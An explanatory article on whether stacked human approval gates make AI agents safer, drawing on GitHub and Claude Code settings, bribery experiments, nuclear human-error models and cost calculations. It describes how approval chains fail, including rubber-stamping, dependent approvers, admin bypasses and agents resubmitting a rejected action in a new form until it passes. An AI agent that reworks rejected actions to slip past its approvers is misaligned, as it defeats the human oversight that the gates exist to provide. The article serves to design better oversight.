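# Do stacked human approvals make AI agents safer? Scrutiny and responsibility when several people must sign off

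## What an approval gate is and why people add a second one

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent's proposed action waits until a person approves or rejects it. Companies put gates in front of agents that run commands, change code, move money or send messages, because a few of those actions do damage that nobody can undo. After something goes wrong, many companies add a second approval, and sometimes a third. Two or more gates that an action must pass in a row are called *stacked gates*. The extra person may catch what the first one let through, but may also give the first one a reason to check less carefully. Banks and hospitals have long had this problem, and software teams that use AI agents now have it too.

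An *AI agent* is a language model plus software that lets it take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software (the *harness*) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next step. A model that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

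An *action* is anything the agent does through a tool, such as running a program, editing a file or emailing a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers looked irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, so the figure is an estimate. The low share explains why approvers spend most of their time reviewing harmless actions.

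### How a gate works

The gate sits in the harness, between the model's plan and the world.

1. The agent writes out an action, say a command that deletes a folder, and passes it to the harness.
2. The harness compares the action with a set of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a typical order: block whatever is on the deny list, run whatever is on the allow list, and send the rest to a person.
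3. The harness holds the action and shows the person a description of it.
4. The person approves or rejects. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the person can also change the action first.
5. Approval releases the action. After a rejection the agent usually looks for another route to the same goal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, so one "no" may simply produce a different request.

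*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds similar logic in several companies' products and includes one more requirement, that the agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. People can later use the record to check who gave approval.

Step 3 is weaker than it sounds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. This tells the reviewer what the agent is about to type, but can reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code somebody has put in the script.

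An approver can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is letting a harmful action through, and a *false rejection* is blocking a sound one. Some tools also let the approver approve a whole session with a single click, which removes the gate for every later action that approval covers.

### One code change, three gates

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error on a shop's checkout page.

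The first gate is the developer's own permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that stops and asks for permission before most file edits, commands and network connections. Manual mode used to be the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a second model would review each action in the user's place unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

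The second gate is a colleague's review. The finished fix becomes a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the shared code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project can require approvals for pull requests. If GitHub's own Copilot wrote the fix, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a required approval must come from a reviewer other than the developer who assigned the task. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's automated review count towards the required number, though the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If a team runs its agents in auto mode and lets Copilot supply the one required review, no person has to approve anything until the release.

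The release is the third gate. The job that puts the new code on the live site stops, and a reviewer gets a notification. The job receives the passwords and keys it needs if the reviewer approves, and GitHub marks the run as failed if the reviewer rejects it. A team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, but only one has to approve, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. Listing six reviewers therefore still gives the team only one check, and each of them can leave it to someone else. Administrators can skip the gate unless the team has turned that option off.

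Of these three approvers, one reviewed a string of commands, another a set of changed lines, and the third a release. If the agent had tried to delete a customer database while working on the fix, only the first approver could have stopped it. The colleague would have seen only a correct change to the rounding. Anyone judging a chain like this should therefore count the gates that could stop a particular harm, because the total number of approvals will often overstate the protection.

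### Approving in turn and watching together

Two people can also oversee an agent at the same time without an approval gate. A person who approves each decision is usually called *in the loop*, and one who monitors and steps in when something looks wrong is called *on the loop*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses both terms. A team can also divide the monitoring, as in the medical case that *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes, where one person monitors how the system runs overall while clinicians evaluate individual outputs.

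If nobody responds, an approval gate holds the action, which is slow but safe, whereas monitoring lets it go ahead even if it is harmful. A monitor who leans too heavily on colleagues fails by not intervening, while an approver who does the same fails by clicking "approve" without properly examining the action. When approvers sign off in sequence, the second also knows that the first said yes, unless the system hides it.

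As Claude Code users gain experience, they replace approval gates with monitoring, at least to some degree. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

### Five terms that are easy to mix up

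The *four-eyes principle* requires a second person to confirm an action before it takes effect. Banks call their version maker-checker, where one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The principle doesn't specify how carefully anyone must review the action. The other four terms describe ways people can follow it and still let a bad action through.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. An approver may notice something odd but leave it for the next person to raise. *Social loafing* means that people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. An approver who loafs skims the request and so doesn't notice anything odd.

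*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can be severe even when a single approver oversees a single agent. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of care that comes with answering many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic now reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

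One way to tell diffusion, loafing, fatigue and automation bias apart is to ask what would make each go away. Removing the second approver should make diffusion and loafing fade, but not the other two. Cutting the queue from two hundred requests to five should ease fatigue. Automation bias might survive both changes, because it comes from the approver's trust in the machine. All four look alike from outside because they can lead to *rubber-stamping*, which is approving without examining. Time pressure has the same result. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review to keep work moving.

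### Two expectations about the second person

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, but as the white paper goes on to say, each could also blame the other three.

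Companies that add an approval after a failure are betting that it will make another failure less likely. After an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon said it had added "mandatory peer review for production access". (The company blamed misconfigured access controls and denied a newspaper report that AI was the cause.) In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon told engineers to get two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems during a 90-day reset, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider. How much this had to do with AI is disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, and Amazon's denial of it. The company also told Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, that it had introduced no new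 approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. None of these accounts includes a count of what the extra reviewers caught.

Adding a second approver seems like a good safeguard because a harmful action then has to get past both people. The approvers don't need to be exceptionally skilled, as long as they miss different things. For example, a colleague from another team may know that the checkout page feeds the tax records when the first approver doesn't. The first approver may also take more care, knowing that someone else will see the result.

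A second approval could also weaken review, even if neither approver is lazy. The first approver expects a second check, and the second reasonably treats a respected colleague's approval as evidence that the action is fine. Each therefore puts in less effort, and if both cut back enough, they could catch fewer problems together than one person who knew that nobody else would look.

The two sides disagree about *dependence*, the degree to which one approver's miss makes the next approver's miss more likely. Ordinary approval logs can't settle the disagreement, since a second approver may reject almost nothing because the first approver is excellent, because the agent rarely does harm, or because the second approver isn't reading the requests.

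A test with *planted errors*, known bad items put into the queue on purpose, could distinguish between these expectations. Some approvers would review the items alone, believing theirs was the only check. Others would review the same items as the first or second approver in a chain. If the extra person simply adds another chance to catch an error, first approvers should catch as many as solo approvers do, and second approvers should catch as many of the first approvers' misses as solo approvers catch of those same items. If people rely on each other, one or both of those rates should drop. The items have to be the same because some errors are hard for everyone, so two people could both miss them without relying on each other. The result could also be mixed, with each person checking less carefully but the chain as a whole still catching more errors than a solo approver.

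### How much agent work gets any human review

The best numbers come from public code on GitHub, and they cover only a single review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed agent-written pull requests that had been merged into projects' shared code. In mid-2025, more than half had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written changes.

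In the same study, the developer who had set the agent going was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent pull requests, against 21.5% for human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human changes depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) used the stricter definition, counting only reviewers other than the author, and found that 55.7% of 230 merged agent changes from May and June 2026 had a human reviewer, though the sample is small.

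*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, including ones that projects never accepted, 61.4% had no recorded review, and the paper's counts work out to 15.9% with any human reviewer. But in the projects where agents could be compared with people, about 30% of agent changes and 31% of human ones had a human reviewer. Much of the gap seems to come from which projects agents work on. A person can also read a change without leaving a trace on GitHub.

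Direct studies of stacked human approvals for agent actions are scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even for a single approver, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing AI suggestions apply to actions an agent takes by itself. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that researchers call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. Most of the mechanisms in those studies are supported by argument rather than measurement. The evidence on what a second approver does comes mainly from studies of people checking other people's work.

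## Deciding what the extra approval is for: mistakes, misconduct or a legal duty

Suppose an agent at a furniture company proposes to pay a supplier €48,000, into a bank account the company has never used. Payments of that size need two approvals. Whether the second approval helps depends on what has gone wrong.

The agent may have misread the invoice, which says €4,800. Almost anyone who knows enough to recognise an error can catch this by opening the invoice themselves and comparing it with the payment. But the supplier may instead be a shell company that belongs to the employee who instructed the agent. The invoice and the payment then match, so a colleague could check every digit and still approve. To stop this, the approver must gain nothing from the payment and be willing to ask who the supplier is. Or nothing may be wrong, and the company may need the second approval only because a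 law or a contract requires it. The approver then has to be whoever the rule prescribes, even if the signature adds little protection.

Someone who suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. The employee's best friend on the team may be quick to spot a wrong digit but unlikely to report a fraud. Honest people can also all miss the same mistake, as three approvers did in 2020 when Citibank accidentally paid out almost $900 million. A company should therefore write down what each approval is for before deciding who gives it.

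### Splitting the work so that nobody can steal alone

*Segregation of duties* means dividing a task among several people so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it. In a company's payments, one employee might add suppliers to the system, another enter payments, a third release them, and a fourth compare the bank statement with the books. Maker-checker is the split between entering and releasing, which the payment software usually enforces by blocking the person who entered a payment from releasing it.

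Requiring a second approval forces a thief to recruit an accomplice, which is hard. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank cashier who wants to swindle the bank but needs a colleague's approval. The cashier has to find somebody willing to cheat without approaching an honest colleague, who might report the attempt. The cashier must also trust the accomplice not to run off with the money, and someone who would cheat the bank may well cheat the cashier too. An honest checker can therefore prevent a fraud before anyone submits it for approval. A checker who approves everything unread offers no such protection, because the cashier no longer needs an accomplice.

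Many thieves do find an accomplice. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which collaborators carried out 51.4% of the frauds, and a KPMG analysis in which 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded. We can't tell from these figures how well segregation of duties works, because they cover only detected frauds, and a control that stops lone thieves would raise the share of frauds committed by groups.

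Agents can undo segregation of duties without anyone deciding to. If one agent adds suppliers, enters payments and reconciles the accounts, whoever can instruct that agent controls all three duties again. A human still releases the payment, but the records they would check all come from that agent. The company could avoid this by running separate agents with separate logins, each under a different person.

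### Are two officials harder to bribe than one?

Economists have tested the four-eyes principle against corruption in the laboratory, and the results are less reassuring than its popularity suggests. In Schikora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game whose instructions did not mention corruption. A client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the money, in which case most of it went to the public, or keep it and choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the client, but it cost the official 4 and the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for another bribe.

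In some groups, two officials decided together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to chat. If they couldn't agree after that, the deal failed, so either official could block any deal by holding out.

Officials who decided alone completed 25% of the possible deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time.

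Schikora's records of the pairs' first choices help explain the gap. When each official received the full bribe, both wanted to do the favour from the start in about 24% of the deals, close to the rate for a single official. In another 23%, one official objected at first but then gave way. Objectors gave way in 73% of disagreements under this arrangement, compared with 53% when the pair split the bribe. On these numbers, nearly all the extra corruption came from officials who could have vetoed the deal but dropped their objection.

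The chat messages show how that happened. Only about 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to others. A statement in favour of continuing the bribery followed more than three quarters of these objections in the same conversation, and 82% of those cases ended in a completed deal. Schikora concludes that pairs are better than individuals at working out what is most profitable in the long run, and that arguments for profit prevail over objections about harm.

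Both officials profited from the deal and neither had an error to find, so the experiment doesn't measure how well two honest people check an agent's work. It's more relevant to approvers who want the same outcome. Two engineers who share a bonus for shipping on Friday have a mild version of the officials' problem. If one objects to a risky change, the other may have anywhere from a minute to an afternoon to persuade them to approve it.

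### Why the experiments disagree

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in paying bribes and in taking them, except that German women were more honest in groups. The experiment's data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

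Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two people on the paying side to agree before offering a bribe. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) reports that this made no difference when participants played once but reduced bribery when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, also found that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption, because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept.

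One possible explanation is whether the deciders could talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that they could in Schikora's experiment and in Frank and colleagues', but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten tested this with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and only some pairs could chat beforehand.

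Without the chat, each official accepted about half the bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, the individual rate was similar, at 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases and both rejected in 38%, up from 25%. Talking seems to have made the officials agree more often, which in an approval gate would mean more dependence between approvers, without making them much more likely to accept bribes overall.

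Horten's work is a student's seminar paper, and its stakes were tiny. Participants received snacks instead of money, and the damage to society from each successful bribe was a blank sheet of paper that Horten tore up. No officials decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether a pair is worse than one person. Still, conversation could explain much of the disagreement between the larger studies, though they also differ in other ways, such as whether the extra person was on the side offering the bribe or the side receiving it.

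Uncertainty about the other person also appears to make collusion harder. Andrighetto and colleagues had participants play a game in which they could cheat the experimenter together but also double-cross each other. Participants cheated together more successfully when they could see how everyone in their group had behaved before, and double-crossed each other more when they had less information. For the furniture company, this suggests picking the second approver at random, from qualified people outside the employee's team, after the agent has proposed the payment, so that an employee who wanted to steal wouldn't know whom to recruit. Random selection works poorly when only one colleague understands the action well enough to find a mistake in it. The company may then need one approver to catch mistakes and another to deter misconduct.

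### Sharing the blame without a plan

Two people can also make misconduct easier for each other without planning to, because each can feel that the other was partly responsible. Verbel tested this with 174 students at the University of Nottingham. In one game, an official decided whether to accept a bribe from a citizen. In another, the official decided alone whether to embezzle. Both acts had the same consequences, with the official and one other person each gaining 20 units and a third person losing 40. Participants said they would accept the bribe 59% of the time, but they embezzled 50% of the time.

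Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility, since the briber has already taken part in the wrongdoing by making the offer. Yet once the offer is made, the official alone decides what happens. A second approver is in much the same position, with the final say over something another person has already endorsed. Another possible explanation is that some participants found it harder to turn down an offer than to leave money alone.

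### Is the person who launched the agent its author?

GitHub treats a developer who asks Copilot for a code change as an author rather than an independent reviewer, even though the developer didn't write the code. It doesn't count their approval of Copilot's work towards the required number.

If the aim is to prevent misconduct, GitHub is right not to treat the developer's approval as enough. According to GitHub, the developer chose the task, can send Copilot further instructions in comments, and can add code directly to the same pull request. If the developer's approval were enough, one person could have the agent write a back door and then approve it without anyone else looking.

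The answer is less obvious for mistakes. The developer who launched the agent may check its code for errors as critically as any colleague would, and knows better than anyone what the agent was supposed to do. But the developer is badly placed to notice their own mistakes. If they told the agent to round the tax on every item when the tax office wants it rounded once on the total, the code will do exactly what they asked and will look right to them.

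Any rule like GitHub's depends on the platform having a record of who launched the agent. If a company runs another agent under its own bot account, the platform may record the bot as the author and the developer who launched it as an independent reviewer. The company would then have to log who gave each instruction and bar that person from approving the result.

The reviewer may also be a machine, if administrators let Copilot's approvals count. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval setting lists no exception for changes that Copilot wrote, so teams that turn it on should test whether Copilot can approve its own work. Administrators can limit which files Copilot may approve, for example by excluding the code that handles payments.

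Another loophole matters mostly for misconduct. Repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. An honest administrator may use this power once a year to fix an outage at night, but it also lets a dishonest one merge a change without an accomplice.

### When a rule requires two people

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires two human checks in one case, remote biometric identification (Article 14(5)). This means using AI to identify people, usually at a distance, without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of comparing a face from security-camera footage with pictures from the internet. The rule doesn't cover a stadium entrance where visitors step up to a camera, or a system that only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

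The company using the system may not act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", according to the Act's text as quoted by Blue Note Logic, a compliance-software company. Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

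Nobody has to comply with the rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rule will now apply to biometrics and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Responsibility for the two checks falls on two companies. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the company that uses it has to assign people with the right skills. (The Act also obliges providers to help those people stay aware of automation bias.)

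Article 14(5) won't apply to most AI agents. It would apply to, for example, an agent that receives a face match from a shop's cameras and would then alert the guards. Two people would have to confirm the match before the alert went out. Recital 73 of the Act, part of its explanatory introduction, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. GitHub wouldn't count an approval from the equivalent person. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer before checking the match, so a shop could comply with two people sitting side by side and lose much of the benefit of a fresh examination.

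German banking rules are more specific about who the two people must be. The 2024 version of the Minimum Requirements for Risk Management, issued by the financial supervisor BaFin, requires two votes in favour of a loan that carries significant risk, one from the department that brings in the business and one from a department independent of it. If they disagree, the bank has to refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level. This rule addresses both misconduct and mistakes, because the independent department has less to gain from the loan and also has to form its own judgement of the borrower. An agent could weaken the check on mistakes while leaving the bank in compliance, because both departments might base their votes on the same agent's summary of the borrower's accounts instead of analysing the accounts separately.

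## Calculating how much a second approval can add

Two loan departments that vote on the same summary tend to miss the same problems, so the second vote protects the bank less than it seems to. To see how much less, suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions a month that need approval, 10 of them harmful and 990 sound. Each approver misses 30% of the harmful actions and rejects 5% of the sound ones.

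These rates are invented, but people who review an agent's actions do about this well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants approved or rejected every action an AI assistant proposed over a simulated day. They approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, which the paper calls *overreach*. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required, and spent around eight seconds on each request. But 7 of the 18 actions in the study were overreach, while only one in a hundred is harmful in the example here. People tend to miss more problems when problems are rare, so real approvers may miss more than 30%.

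One gate lets 3 harmful actions through each month. If a second approver reviews whatever the first one approved, and also misses 30% of the harmful actions that reach them, 0.9 get through each month, or about 11 a year instead of 36. Together, the two approvers catch 91% of the harmful actions rather than 70%. A third approver would raise that to 97.3%, but would stop only about 0.6 more actions a month, because so few are left to catch.

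*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) does the same calculation for people inspecting components, then tests whether pairs match it. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for rare targets. Those who worked alone found 39.8%, so two independent people should have found about 64%. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9%. They beat the prediction because each member found more than the solo participants did, about 50% for the first inspectors and 46% for the second. At those higher rates, two independent people would find roughly 73%, so the pairs fell slightly short. With only about 20 people in each group, that shortfall could be due to chance.

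### When both approvers miss the same actions

The figure of 0.9 assumes that the second approver catches 70% of the actions the first one missed, but those actions may be harder to catch than average. Suppose five of the ten harmful actions are obvious and five are subtle. Each approver misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, which is still 30% overall. Of the 3 actions the first approver misses in an average month, 2.5 are subtle, and the second approver misses half of those too. About 1.3 harmful actions then get through instead of 0.9, even if neither approver influences the other.

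*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the insight that separately written programs will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

Approvers with different strengths can do better than independence predicts. Suppose five of the harmful actions are code changes and five are payments. An engineer misses 10% of the bad code and 50% of the bad payments, and an accountant does the reverse. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they let through only 0.5 harmful actions a month.

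A company will rarely know its approvers' miss rates in this much detail. Analysts who estimate human error in nuclear plants have the same problem, and many of them use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It starts with *N*, the rate at which the second person would fail without any influence from the first. It then raises that rate according to one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the equations, which give these results for the example:

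| Dependence | Second approver's miss rate after the first has missed | With N = 30% | Harmful actions caught by the chain | Harmful actions let through each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 91% | 0.9 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 33.5% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 40% | 88% | 1.2 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 65% | 80.5% | 1.95 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% | 3.0 |

The equations can be read as describing a second approver who sometimes copies the first one's decision and otherwise checks properly. Under high dependence, they copy half the time. They miss everything the first approver missed in that half and 30% of it in the other half, which averages 65%. Under moderate dependence they copy one decision in seven, and under low dependence one in twenty.

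Low and moderate dependence make little difference in the example because the approvers already miss so much. They matter far more when approvers are careful. If each approver misses only 1% of harmful actions, two independent approvers would both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence raises that to about one in 1,700, roughly six times as many, and high dependence raises it to about one in 200. A company should therefore be suspicious of a tiny number it gets by multiplying two small error rates.

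Automated gates can have the same problem. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful agent actions. Together they missed 5.2%, whereas independent errors would have given 1.1%. The result is close to what THERP's high dependence level would give.

### How much evidence supports the dependence levels

The levels are guesses. Yang and Park report that nobody documented a technical basis for them, and that THERP's handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have still used them unchanged for more than forty years.

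Yang and Park began the revision with data from students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. They replaced the five equations with a single formula, in which dependence ranges from 0% to 100%. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14.3% and 50%. For eight pairs of actions, they then looked at how often a student who failed the first action also failed the second. Their estimates of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, so every pair was above the moderate level.

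These estimates, which Yang and Park call preliminary, are too unreliable to replace the old values. Each comes from 12 to 16 attempts and only one or two double failures. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have scored zero. Yang and Park also assumed that, without dependence, a student would fail at an action only 0.1% of the time. The students actually failed at the first action in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time, and a higher assumed rate would have produced lower estimates. The same student performed both actions, so the data don't measure how well one person checks another.

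An analyst must also decide which level fits the case. The usual criteria are whether the same crew performs both actions, close together in time, in the same place and without new information. *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) warns against applying these criteria mechanically. Two crews can share a misunderstanding for years, and a second checker with the same mindset as the first isn't truly independent.

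The kind of error also matters. According to *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a slip by one person doesn't make the next person's error more likely, but a misunderstanding does. If the first approver meant to click "reject" and hit the wrong button, the second approver has the usual chance of catching the problem. If the first approver misunderstood what a script does, the second may misunderstand it in the same way, unless they see something that corrects the impression.

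Whaley and Kelly also explain how SPAR-H, a simpler method that borrows THERP's equations, treats longer chains. It counts the third error in a row as at least moderately dependent on the one before, and the fourth as at least highly dependent. The rule is meant for checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship makes them likely to rely on each other. If the agent's mistake counts as the first error, three such approvers would let through 0.78 harmful actions a month, almost three times the 0.27 expected if their errors were independent. The third approver would stop only about 0.4 a month, or five a year.

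### How careless two approvers can be before one does better

The figures so far apply when each approver is as careful as they would be alone. If approvers rely on each other, their catch rates fall, and if those rates fall far enough, the pair does worse than one person who still catches 70%.

A solo approver misses 30% of the harmful actions. Two independent approvers who each miss a share *m* together let through *m* × *m*, which exceeds 30% once *m* is above √0.3, or about 55%. So the pair does worse than the solo approver only if each of them catches less than about 45%. Three independent approvers do worse only if each catches less than about 33%.

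Both members of a pair would have to miss more than a third of what they usually catch before the company would be better off with one of them working alone. If only one gets careless, and their errors are independent, the pair can't do worse than the solo approver, because the other still catches 70% of whatever reaches them.

When the two approvers' decisions are dependent, their catch rates can fall much less before the pair does worse than a solo approver. Under high dependence, this happens once each member's catch rate falls below about 58%, only a sixth below the solo approver's 70%. Carelessness and dependence may also occur together, since an approver who checks less has more reason to go along with a colleague's decision. Only experiments can show how much people actually reduce their effort, and the results depend on what the second person sees.

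A second approval can also help but add less than expected. If two independent approvers each catch 55% of harmful actions, together they catch about 80%, instead of the 91% the company hoped for. The gain is then about half what the company expected.

### What the second gate costs

A second approver also blocks sound actions. One approver rejects about 50 of them a month. A second rejects 5% of the 940 or so that the first approved, which raises the total to about 97. In Cymek's experiment, false alarms also nearly doubled, from an average of 1.6 for solo inspectors to 3.0 for pairs.

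The second gate therefore stops 2.1 more harmful actions a month but blocks 47 more sound ones, about 22 for each harmful action. It is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than about 22 times as bad as a wrongly blocked sound one. Deleting a customer database is easily that much worse than delaying a routine clean-up by an afternoon, but sending a clumsy internal email is probably not 22 times as bad as holding up a good one.

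High dependence cuts the extra harmful actions stopped from 2.1 to about 1. If both approvers miss the same harmful actions but disagree about which sound ones look suspicious, the second approval still blocks 47 more sound actions, and the break-even rises to about 45. If the second approver instead copies the first one's decision half the time, the second approval blocks only about 24 more sound actions. The break-even then stays at 22, because copying halves both the extra harmful actions stopped and the extra sound actions blocked.

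The calculation so far leaves out the reviewers' time. Suppose a false rejection costs €20 and each review takes €2 of the second approver's time. Two independent gates then cost about €2,800 a month more than one gate does, and two thirds of that is for reviewing. A harmful action would have to cost more than about €1,300 for the second gate to save money, compared with about €450 if reviewing were free. The second approver would need about two hours a month at eight seconds per request, which is how long participants took in the overreach study, and almost eighty hours at five minutes per request.

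The break-even depends even more on how rare harm is. If one action in a thousand were harmful, the break-even would rise from 22 to about 226. Suppose instead that the company can identify 100 risky actions that include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If it sends only those to a second approver, the break-even falls below 3, and the second approver reviews about 90 requests instead of 940.

### The general model

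These calculations are a special case of a model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which compares ways for an organisation to combine the decisions of people who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, as with stacked approvals. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one person rejects goes to another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

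Let *m* be each approver's miss rate and *f* their rate of false rejections. Translated into these terms, Sah and Stiglitz's condition says that a second gate pays when

harmful actions × cost of each × m(1 − m) > sound actions × cost of blocking each × f(1 − f).

The term m(1 − m) is the chance that the first approver misses a harmful action and the second catches it. The term f(1 − f) is the chance that the first accepts a sound action and the second rejects it. With the example's numbers, the condition gives the break-even of 22.

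Sah and Stiglitz explain the condition by asking what to do when two reviewers disagree. If both approvers in the example reviewed all 1,000 actions, they would disagree about 98 of them, of which 94 would be sound and four harmful. Requiring both approvals blocks all 98, which makes sense only if the harm from the four would outweigh the value of the 94.

The condition also shows that a second gate helps most when *m* is 50%, where m(1 − m) is largest. It adds little when approvers are excellent, because few harmful actions get past the first, or when they are terrible, because the second will probably miss most of them too. A company whose approvers miss 90% of harmful actions should therefore improve the first review before adding a second.

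If harm costs less than 22 times as much as a false rejection, a second person can still help, but by reviewing what the first one rejected and releasing the sound actions. Mixtures of the two structures can do better still. This is what several arrangements would achieve each month if everyone's errors were independent:

| Rule | Harmful actions let through | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
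| One approver | 3.0 | 50 |
| Two approvers, both must approve | 0.9 | 97 |
| Two approvers, either can approve | 5.1 | 2 |
| Three approvers, any two must approve | 2.2 | 7 |
| Two must approve, but rejected actions go to another pair | 1.7 | 9 |

The last two arrangements are better than a single approver on both counts. The appeal to another pair also adds fairly little work, because that pair would receive only about 106 actions a month. Sah and Stiglitz show that even very fallible people could make perfect decisions with enough layers of this kind, and that only the cost of adding layers prevents it.

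Agents can accidentally turn a hierarchy into something closer to a polyarchy, because they often try again after a rejection. If an agent can resubmit a rejected harmful action once in a new form, and the approvers at two independent gates judge each version afresh, the action's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 17%. With four attempts in total, the chance is 31%, slightly higher than with a single gate and one attempt. Showing approvers what they or their colleagues have already rejected would make repeated attempts less likely to succeed.

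The model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Li and Hai (2026) drop it in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, where errors can coincide to different degrees on good and bad proposals. The more errors coincide on bad proposals, the more bad proposals pass a rule that requires everyone's approval. When errors coincide more on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can even become weaker evidence that a proposal is good.

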